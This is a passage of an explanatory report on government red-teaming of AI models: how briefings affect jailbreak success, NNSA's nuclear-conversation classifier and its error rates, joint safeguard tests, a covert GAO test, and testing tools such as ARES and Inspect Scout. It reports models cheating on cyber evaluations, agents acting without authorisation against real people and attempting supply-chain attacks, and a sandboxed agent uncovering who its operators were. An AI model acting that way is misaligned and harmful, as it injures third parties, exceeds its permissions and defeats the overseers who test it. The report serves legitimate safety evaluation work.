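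Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation in which they varied only the instructions. They took five real briefings written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each briefing for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, from a broad category down to one specific harm. This produced 45 versions.

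An AI agent did the testing, with no human testers. It followed each version of the instructions, wrote 100 hostile prompts and refined them automatically against each of five target models. This produced 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 were usable after technical failures. Another AI model scored the responses on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted a score of six or more as a success. The attacking agent, its method and the scoring stayed the same throughout.

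The success rate was higher with long instructions (19.2%) than with medium-length ones (14.9%), and higher with examples (21.7%) than without (14.4%). It was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%).

The researchers found that the kind of harm testers were instructed to look for affected their odds of success nearly as much as the model they were testing. Switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, by a factor of about 1.24, and switching to a different model changed them by about 1.31. For example, if 17% of attempts succeed, the odds are 17 to 83. Multiplying those odds by 1.24 raises the success rate to about 20%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21%.

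This makes comparing exercises risky. Suppose one team gets harmful answers from model A in 20% of its attempts, and another gets them from model B in 17%. If the teams had different briefings, that alone could explain the gap, and model B may be no safer than model A. The same problem arises when an agency rewrites its instructions between tests of two versions of one model and then reports progress.

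Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions or, where that would be dangerous, describing them on each of the thirteen points. A government agency could probably say how long its sessions lasted, who the testers were and how they scored the answers without revealing anything about weapons.

The exact percentages should not be applied to human experts. Language models react strongly to small changes in wording, and Feffer and colleagues consider it almost inevitable that instructions would have some effect on AI testers. A virologist who finds a briefing vague can ask the organiser what it means or rely on years of laboratory experience. The researchers also controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples, the definitions and, largely, the length came from the five original briefings, so some other feature of those briefings may explain the differences.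 The pattern recurred when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target. That strengthens the case for disclosing instructions, but measuring how much a briefing affects human specialists would require a similar experiment with them.

### The session

Testers then question the model, follow up the answers that look promising and abandon the rest. UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted about three months, far longer than the two-week maximum in Feffer and colleagues' range. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI used what UK AISI had already found to build special configurations for testing. Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers at critical stages.

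Both companies argue that longer collaborations get more out of testers than a single evaluation does. One of CAISI's findings supports this. Its team discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team found a way around those protections only after further analysis. If the exercise had ended sooner, CAISI might have recorded both weaknesses as harmless.

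Working closely with developers can also limit what testers look for. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. He was talking about company employees, but government testers who meet a developer every week and work from its documents could do the same. One way to check for this would be to bring in a few testers who haven't seen the documents.

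The work can also be hard on the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects accounts from earlier research and the press in which red-teamers describe guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Content moderators suffer similar problems from reviewing disturbing material. Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teamers face an additional strain because they have to play a malicious person and draw the material out of the model themselves.

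The argument that role-play with a chatbot can cause distress rests partly on analogy. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when the character communicated only by text. This makes distress from chatbot role-play plausible, but it doesn't show how often it occurs. Red-teamers in an early Anthropic study, for instance, felt positive about their tasks.

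Ren and colleagues found little support for testers who struggle. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological help, and one tester said staff were responsible for their own mental health. In one team, managers gradually moved all testing of AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

Neither study focused on weapons specialists, who mostly read technical answers rather than graphic scenes. Secrecy may be a greater burden for them, because a security clearance or non-disclosure agreement limits whom they can talk to after a bad day. Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing protective practices from actors, therapists and conflict photographers, who also enter disturbing situations for work. Zhang and colleagues propose training new testers on material that gradually becomes more severe.

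### Rating the answers

After a session, the organisers need to assess what the transcripts show. In OpenAI's expert probing, the specialists filled in surveys rating how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where it gave detailed help with individual steps and where it offered only summaries.

The rating for novices is the less reliable of the two, because an expert has to guess what would stop a beginner and may have forgotten how many small things a beginner does not know. An uplift study with real novices and a safe task would replace the guess with a measurement, but it takes more time and people.

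Reviewers can also rate the model's expertise on a scale. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report of September 2026, summarises how reviewers rated Mythos 5.1. The consensus was that it could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some reviewers thought it matched a knowledgeable specialist, but all agreed that it was not a world-leading expert.

That is a fair amount of agreement, but the group was small. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the same report, observes that most of Anthropic's conclusion depends on human-run tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, replacing one cautious chemist with a less cautious one could noticeably change the result.

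Few practitioners seem ready to trust software with the ratings, though doing so would solve the shortage. Ren and colleagues asked fifteen red-teamers about automated tools, and eleven had high hopes for them but did not rely on those available. One explained that a person still needed to judge some content.

### Telling the developer

UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's protections. OpenAI addressed some by changing its software and others by changing how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. CAISI found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Work with a government can also lead to a new safeguard. Anthropic's partnership with NNSA, for example, produced the nuclear classifier described in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

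Companies are more willing to publish stories like these than accounts of reports they ignored. Ren and colleagues heard about some unwelcome findings in their interviews. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a finding that calls the basic design into question can delay the launch.

One team found it could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather forecasting system. The leaders at first thought the team's made-up disaster warnings might be good for publicity, but later ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the defending team to win. On the fifth day of another exercise, a manager hinted at the same preference. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, on the theory that regulators would go after the worst offender.

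These stories cannot show how common such pressure is. The interviewees were mostly young, more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming, and several joined the study through other participants. Still, the stories suggest a reason for outsiders to do some of the testing. A government tester does not answer to the product manager whose launch is at stake, although an agency that relies on a company to grant access voluntarily may still hesitate to upset it.

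### Testing again

Fixes need testing because developers can misjudge whether they work. In the OpenAI exercise, UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The later rounds also measured how much effort a successful attack took. Towards the end, according to OpenAI, finding an attack that worked across the whole system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

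The easiest way to retest a model is to repeat attacks from earlier rounds of testing, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. On one set of attempts to get prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Using the same set makes the comparison between models fairer. However, a developer that knows the old attacks can prepare for them, so the improvement against new ones may be smaller.

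A fix that blocks only the original attack can also pass a retest while leaving the underlying weakness in place. When government testers found an attack that worked broadly against Anthropic's safeguards, the company restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Testers had to look for new attacks of the same kind to check whether the redesign worked, because repeating the original could not establish that. Anthropic has continued to give them access to its latest systems.

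## What have government red-teams tested, and what changed as a result?

Governments have published more about the agreements that allow them to test AI models than about what their testers found. The fullest public account concerns nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists questioned Anthropic's Claude models for about a year, then helped the company build a program that looks for worrying conversations about such weapons. Their findings about the models are still secret, but Anthropic has described how the program was developed and its error rate in a test.

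### Questioning Claude about nuclear weapons

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before Biden signed NSM-25, so the memorandum's nuclear clause set deadlines for a kind of testing that had already started. Axios made the work public that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA wanted to know whether people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons, and whether it would share dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

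The pilot was due to run until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to also test a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the subject was sensitive, but Axios reported that the company planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025 Anthropic was still working with NNSA on such evaluations.

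It is hard to tell from these accounts whether NNSA was running a capability test, a safeguard test or both. Checking that a model does not share dangerous information sounds like a safeguard test, but a weapons specialist would also want to know what the model could say with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's description leaves out whether NNSA had a version without safeguards, how many specialists took part and how many hours they spent.

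### From risk indicators to a classifier

After the year of red-teaming, the two organisations started working on ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic describes the process roughly like this:

1. NNSA used its red-teaming to draw up a list of risk indicators. These are signs that separate a conversation about developing nuclear weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it.
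2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless in real time.
3. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, meaning prompts that no real user had sent. Some were concerning and some were harmless.
4. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the labels the prompts should have received.
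5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

The synthetic set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. A company spokesperson said that using real conversations would have compromised users' privacy. NNSA also had to keep some information secret, and Anthropic considered this information gap between a security agency and a private company harder to deal with than the engineering.

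The list of indicators made it possible to work around the secrecy. A weapons specialist who has spent months questioning a model can describe what a suspicious conversation looks like without revealing which answers would be correct, just as a customs officer can learn which combinations of goods to report without learning what someone could make from them. The classifier can then apply that description to far more conversations than any team of specialists could read.

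The classifier's indicators describe conversations that worry NNSA, and someone can have such a conversation with a model that knows nothing useful. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the indicators whether Claude gave any dangerous answers during the year of testing.

### What does 96% accuracy mean?

In the test with synthetic prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier flagged, and Axios later corrected the error.

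All the classifier's mistakes were missed harmful prompts, and they made up 3.8% of the test set. If the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, then about 73% of the set (3.8 ÷ 5.2) was harmful. In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 81 harmless ones.

The overall accuracy depends heavily on this mix. A program that flagged everything would have scored 73% on the test, and one that flagged nothing would score almost 100% on real conversations, because very few of them are harmful. The 96% figure therefore gives little idea of how well the classifier works in practice. The two error rates, together with how rare harmful conversations are, give a better idea.

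The classifier raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.7% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore rules out false-alarm rates above about 3.7%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%.

Small rates like these matter a great deal when harmful conversations are rare. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful ones that the classifier detects, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged conversations that really are harmful is then:

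*dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For example, imagine a million conversations about nuclear subjects, of which 100 (one in 10,000) are harmful. These numbers are invented. With a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier catches about 95 of the 100 and misses 5. The number of harmless conversations it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
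|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 0.3% |

Anthropic's test result is consistent with every row of the table. For half the flags in this example to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless conversations. To show that the rate was that low, Anthropic would need to test about 32,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

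A larger share of flags would be correct if harmful conversations were more common. If one in 100 were harmful, about half the flags would be correct even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare but gives no figure for how many of them are harmful.

### The classifier in use

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

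A second tool then examined several flagged conversations together and, with that extra context, correctly identified them as harmless. A second check like this can make a weak flag useful. In the row of the table with a 1% false-alarm rate, a second check that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the true ones would leave about 95 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones, few enough for a person to read. A mistaken flag also does less damage if it leads to another check than if it gets someone's account closed. However, Anthropic gives no error rates for the second tool, which could wrongly clear a harmful conversation. A second check also can't catch harmful conversations that the classifier never flagged.

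There is less evidence about what the classifier misses. In one unplanned trial, Anthropic's own red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This was a fair test of whether the classifier worked outside the laboratory. But the red-teamers had no reason to try to evade a classifier they didn't know about, as a careful attacker would, and Anthropic does not report how many prompts they sent. The 94.8% detection rate has a similar weakness because the synthetic prompts were based on NNSA's examples. If Anthropic also used the same prompts both to refine the classifier and to calculate its final score, that score will be somewhat too high.

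Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Wide adoption matters because a user whom one company detects can switch to another company's model, or download an open-weight model and run it where nobody monitors the conversation.

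### Should AI companies handle nuclear risks?

Some nuclear safety experts are wary of involving AI companies in nuclear matters at all. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) is mainly about proposals to use language models to license nuclear reactors, but two of its arguments are also relevant to NNSA's project.

One concern among critics is that AI companies lack the experience and expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. A model trained on sensitive nuclear data may also retain some of it, which outsiders might then extract. The critics extend this concern from reactor licensing to defence work, citing a partnership between OpenAI and the American national laboratories.

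Anthropic partly agrees, saying that a company cannot easily assess the risk alone because nuclear information is sensitive. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in 2024 that her agency was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". The classifier's design also partly addresses the concern about secrets, because NNSA decided what was safe to share and withheld the rest. But anyone who obtained the list of indicators would know which signs to avoid, and each additional company that holds a copy makes a leak more likely.

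Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that people can get around any guardrail, since researchers have repeatedly found attacks that work across generative AI models. This is a good reason not to rely on the classifier alone, but a weaker reason not to have one. Most people who try to misuse a model are not experts at evading classifiers, and even an expert would have to do it without being detected. Anthropic uses the classifier as one part of a larger system for detecting misuse.

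Both partners also had interests beyond safety. Axios describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, and a week before the red-teaming became public, Anthropic announced a deal to offer Claude to American intelligence agencies. Anthropic therefore stood to gain from the project whatever NNSA found, as long as the work continued. NNSA is exploring AI for designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*. These interests don't make the testing less genuine, and an agency that plans to use such models has good reason to learn their faults.

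### Joint tests before release, 2024

While NNSA worked on nuclear risks, the American and British AI safety institutes tested models together. In April 2024 they agreed to run joint tests and to share research, model access and expert staff. After the American institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, NIST announced that the institute would suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

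The institutes published two joint evaluations that year of models they had tested before release: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore went to both NNSA's specialists and the two institutes within a few months. Each of these early tests was tied to a particular launch. The following year's work lasted longer and was mainly meant to find and fix faults.

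### An AI agent and safeguards against misuse, 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described three pieces of work with CAISI and UK AISI. Testers used software in all three, but people chose what to attack and interpreted what they found:

| | CAISI with OpenAI | UK AISI with OpenAI | Both agencies with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Classifiers that screen for misuse, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
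| When | July 2025 | From May 2025 | Over the previous year, before and after release |
| What people did by hand | Experts in cybersecurity and AI agents looked for weaknesses and worked out how to combine them | Experts in red-teaming and biosecurity attacked the safeguards | Government red-teamers attacked successive versions |
| What software did | ChatGPT Agent helped the testers look for its own weaknesses | Automated attacks found some of the faults | An automated system turned a weak attack into an effective one |

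ChatGPT Agent is an AI agent, a system that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. CAISI had already spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models for dangerous knowledge and skills, but in this exercise it tested the security of a product. The imagined attacker was trying to turn the agent against its user, rather than asking it for help with a weapon. This kind of testing is close to the older red-teaming done in computer security.

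OpenAI gave CAISI early access to learn how the agent worked, and CAISI later attacked the released version. It found two weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI, CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time before the company fixed the weaknesses. That is a serious rate for a product with many users, because an attacker who fails with one person can try another.

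In the biological work, UK AISI found faults that could let harmful material pass through OpenAI's products without triggering the systems meant to detect it. OpenAI fixed these by changing the products' configuration, and used other attacks from UK AISI to measure and strengthen its monitoring. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. UK AISI was not solely responsible for the improvement, since OpenAI also ran other tests of its biological safeguards, including three campaigns that took more than 5,000 hours in total.

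The government testers who worked with Anthropic found several ways to get harmful requests past its classifiers. The company patched some and redesigned its safeguards to address others. When it published its account, it was still using the most recent attack to improve its safeguards, so at least one weakness may still have been open. Anthropic says the agencies also influenced its methods by questioning its assumptions about how much evidence it needed to support its threat models, how it should monitor models after release, and how quickly it could respond to problems.

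OpenAI and Anthropic do not report how many weaknesses people found by hand and how many they found with software. The two methods are also hard to separate, because a person may discover a weak attack that a program then refines, or may use an AI agent to search for faults.

The agencies confirmed the work but added little detail. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST mostly refer readers to the companies' accounts. UK AISI says such testing is meant to help developers strengthen their systems and help governments understand the risks. The public can see some of the resulting fixes, but it is much harder to find out whether the findings changed any decisions by officials.

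### A test without the companies' help, 2026

The clearest recent example of government testers questioning models by hand came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress and is not a security agency. The GAO covertly tested public AI products in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*. The investigators tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

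After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, one involving mass casualties and the other economic damage, and assigned two of the products to each scenario. All four products produced what GAO considers "verified, feasible attacks", each in less than 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO's public summary refers to the products only by randomly assigned letters, so readers cannot tell which one gave which answers.

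GAO's investigators tested safeguards under far more realistic conditions than the testers in 2025, who had special access. The investigators used publicly available products, and the companies were not expecting them. This makes a failure harder for a developer to dismiss as something only a tester with special access could achieve.

However, the result doesn't show how much the models added, because the same investigator might have been able to put together a feasible plan in 12 hours with a search engine. To measure uplift, GAO would have needed a second group working without AI. The attacks in the scenarios also needed little specialist knowledge, so the result is a poor guide to whether a model could help with a nuclear or biological weapon.

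The visible consequences so far are modest. Company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety. OpenAI fixed faults during UK AISI's testing, which a developer can't do when the testing is covert, although the finished report can put public pressure on all four companies at once.

### Cyber evaluations, 2026

Much of UK AISI's published work in 2026 covered cyber capabilities, and it relied more on tasks that models carry out by themselves than on conversations with experts. The institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of these simulations. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

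In such evaluations, people design the tasks and investigate odd results, while software does most of the questioning. The investigation matters because a model that cheats may get a high score without having the skill the task was meant to measure. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

One evaluation in 2026 also changed how the testers worked. During a supposedly routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. UK AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets an organisation through the outside software it depends on. By 1 October the institute had made its testing environment more secure, though it acknowledged that work remained. In late September it had also published simulations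 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

US cyber testing of AI models has become harder to follow. The White House completed its unpublished testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents breached several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

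## What does a red-teaming interface do?

The simplest red-teaming interface is a chat window. For national security tests, the software also has to record the answers, control who can access which model, help experts find the answers worth reading, and keep secrets from leaking.

Neither NNSA nor the Department of Energy appears to have published a description of the interface that Biden requested in NSM-25. Tools that other organisations have described publicly are the best guide to what it would have to do.

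### The public record on NNSA's interface

Neither Anthropic nor Axios describes the interface that NNSA's specialists used to question Claude in 2024. Anthropic mentions only "a secure environment", which Axios reported was top secret. The specialists may have had a purpose-built tool or an ordinary chat window on a classified network.

In December 2025, while NSM-25 was still in force, NNSA began a $28.4 million project with money from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. TMF's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* divides the project into three parts. The first uses machine learning to track the edges of wildfires, which can threaten nuclear sites. The second moves a tool for assessing radiological accidents from desktop computers to the cloud. The third is infrastructure to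 "rapidly build, deploy, and rigorously test AI models for nuclear security".

The third part sounds close to what Biden asked for, and TMF gives a similar reason for it, saying that NNSA's limited AI infrastructure prevents it from evaluating models quickly for nuclear security threats. But the project description does not mention red-teaming or an interface, and it does not split the $28.4 million among the three parts. The models could also include ones NNSA builds for its own use. So there is no public basis for saying this money paid for the interface. NNSA has so far committed about $7.8 million across the whole project.

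The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, a budget request, says more about the people who do the testing. It names the Nuclear Threat Science programme as NNSA's lead on how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The department asked for $200 million for the programme, up from $148 million, though this also pays for other work, such as experiments on nuclear materials. One of the programme's aims is to develop and keep experts who can evaluate what frontier models know about nuclear and radiological matters "at appropriate classification levels". NNSA therefore planned to keep evaluating these models in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, whatever software its experts use.

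The interface is easy to confuse with the "integrated testbed" for AI systems suggested in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025), a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). The paper collected advice from 15 national laboratory experts for NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security. Its examples of systems to test are products that guard nuclear sites, such as cameras, video analysis and access control. Reactor companies, regulators and foreign partners could all use the testbed. They would mostly test whether such products work, for example whether a camera system notices an intruder, while red-teamers test whether a chatbot would help an intruder. The experts disagreed about the value of language models in nuclear security, and one saw "no clear use case" for them yet.

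The Department of Energy has been more open about other subjects. In July 2026, its office for cybersecurity and emergency response announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents in power systems (CESER, 2026). The office built it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons. Secrecy is probably why there has been no similar announcement about nuclear red-teaming, but NNSA may also have never finished the interface, or may have made it part of a larger system.

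### What the software has to do

A tester comparing several models needs to put the same questions to each under the same conditions. Inspect, UK AISI's free program for running evaluations, does this for automated tests. AISI's June 2026 guide to the systems around Inspect describes the program as built to make results comparable across different companies' models. A human-led exercise needs similar consistency, as well as a way to limit who can use each model. Limiting access is especially important when a developer has supplied a copy without safeguards.

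The software then has to keep a complete transcript. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of UK AISI, CAISI and other organisations, a transcript can include the questions and answers, the model's standing instructions, its written reasoning, its use of other software, error messages and timestamps. It should also include the model's version and which safeguards were on.

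Branching lets a tester return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different message from there. Suppose a teacher testing the maths tutor from earlier has exchanged six messages with it and is unsure whether to ask for another hint or claim to be a fellow teacher. With branching, the teacher can try both from the same point. In an ordinary chat, the first attempt would become part of the conversation and could affect the second.

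One attempt on each branch is not enough, because language models usually give different answers to the same input. Suppose the tutor gives away the solution 30% of the time whichever approach the teacher takes. There is a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that one branch produces the solution and the other doesn't, so the teacher may wrongly conclude that the wording made the difference. Good software would therefore let the teacher repeat each branch many times.

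Experts also need somewhere to record their ratings, preferably next to the answer they are rating. Separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and detail are more useful than one overall score for danger, because an official who sees only a middling overall score cannot tell whether the answer was detailed but wrong or correct but vague. Testers can then sort conversations by rating and send the most worrying ones to a second expert.

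Protecting sensitive material is harder, partly because it can leak in several directions. Testers must not expose secrets to the developer or to each other without permission, and when they test an AI agent, they must also consider what the agent can find out. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on AISI's own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

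Later that year, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming them. AISI tightened control over agents' internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. A chat model with no tools poses much less of this risk, but an interface that lets experts test agents would need similar controls.

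For ordinary research, Dubois and colleagues advise filtering sensitive information from transcripts before analysing them. A nuclear specialist cannot always remove it, because the sensitive passages may be the ones that need judging. The practical alternative is to keep the whole transcript in a secure facility, so any AI model used to score or summarise it has to run there too.

### How ARES works

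The most detailed public description of such software concerns biological misuse. Faculty, the company that worked with UK AISI on its early safeguard tests, built the Automated Red-teaming Emulation System (ARES) with SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for it. Clarke (2026), who leads Faculty's work on AI safety and security, explains in *Beyond manual red teaming* that experts sometimes get as little as ten hours to explore an entire area of misuse, and may spend part of that time on unproductive questions.

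With ARES, the expert begins by choosing a topic. Four components then do the following:

1. The probe generator writes a batch of varied opening questions on the topic.
2. The conversation simulator plays the part of a red-teamer and continues each conversation with the target model, up to a length the user has set.
3. The rater scores each conversation on criteria that include how accurate, detailed and actionable the answers are, how willing the model was to help, and how much harm could follow. It gives its reasons and cites passages.
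4. The orchestrator runs the other components in repeated rounds. It passes the scores back to the probe generator, which uses the questions that led to high-risk conversations to explore related or neglected areas.

Up to this point, ARES's red-teaming is automated. The expert then opens a web page that lists the conversations, where they can filter them by score and mark or hide them. The expert can also branch any conversation at any message and take over the questioning. If the target were the maths tutor, ARES might find that it gives unusually generous hints about quadratic equations, and the teacher could continue the conversation from the most generous hint.

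The design depends heavily on the rater, because its scores order the list the expert reads and steer the search. If the rater scores long, confident answers too highly, ARES will search for more of them and put them at the top of the list. If it misses a short but dangerous answer, the expert may never open that conversation. Clarke lists the agreement between automated and expert scores as an unsolved problem, and suggests checking the rater against conversations experts have labelled. Experts could also read a random sample of low-scoring conversations to see what they would otherwise miss.

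A nuclear version would face an additional difficulty, because a rater trained only on public text cannot reliably judge whether an answer about a classified weapon design is accurate. NNSA could give the rater access to secret reference material inside a secure facility. It could also use software to score only willingness and detail, which depend less on secret knowledge, and leave accuracy to its specialists.

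### What happened in the ARES trial

Faculty tested ARES with seven biology experts from SecureBio. The experts red-teamed two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, using ARES in one session and a plain chat window called OpenWebUI in another. The organisers balanced the order of the sessions so that practice or tiredness would not consistently favour one tool.

| | ARES | Plain chat window |
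|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | Hundreds across each expert's sessions, in runs of 40 | Median of five per session |
| Main strength | Covering many lines of questioning | Following a few in depth, up to 50 messages |
| Experts' comments | Several found more detailed and actionable answers | Better for creative questions and subtle judgement |

Risk scores generally rose when the experts used ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. Willingness, the model's readiness to help with a hazardous request, rose significantly for both models and is the only criterion Clarke names as doing so. The experts had mixed trust in the automated scoring. They found the reasons and citations it gave helpful, but its judgements still differed too much from theirs.

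The rise in willingness may simply be due to testers holding more conversations. If a model agrees to a hazardous request in 2% of conversations, a tester who holds five conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.98⁵), while a tester who holds 200 has a 98% chance. The second tester will probably rate the model as more willing to cause harm, although it behaves the same way in both sessions. Clarke gives the same explanation and warns that higher scores need to reflect more exposure to risk rather than differences in test setup.

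ARES was useful if it showed the experts real failures that they would otherwise have missed. But changing the software, like changing the briefing, makes scores hard to compare, so an agency that switched from a chat window to ARES could mistake the effect of the switch for a more dangerous model.

The trial was also small, and the people who built the tool ran it. SecureBio helped to develop ARES and supplied all seven experts, who knew which tool they were using. Faculty invites other organisations to use ARES in their own red-teaming, so it has an interest in a good result. Clarke acknowledges that he does not know whether ARES works on models with stronger safeguards, which government testers often face. Faculty has also not established that feeding high scores back into the probe generator consistently produces better questions.

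ARES also lacks a direct measure of coverage. Its scores can rise between rounds because it has found a new area of risk or many versions of the same dangerous answer. Clarke proposes measuring how much of a subject the conversations span. That would help an expert decide when to stop, though it would require some agreement on what the subject contains.

### Reading transcripts with Inspect Scout

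Clarke expects analysis to become the bottleneck when software can produce hundreds of conversations in a session. Evaluators of AI agents already have this problem. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes evaluations that generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. In the United States, CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that having people check every transcript for cheating was not feasible, so the centre used AI reviewers.

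A red-teamer who gets a vague answer can ask the model for more detail, but a person reading the transcript later cannot tell whether the model would have given more unless the conversation can still be continued. Readers can, however, compare thousands of conversations and notice patterns that no single tester would see, such as a model refusing only when a question contains certain words.

UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout for this kind of reading. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, Scout can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel using "scanners", small programs that each look for one thing, such as refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, or attempts to use unavailable tools. A scanner may search for particular words or use a language model to judge the passage. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts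 from AI Agent Evaluations* says that CAISI helped inform the design of some of Scout's features.

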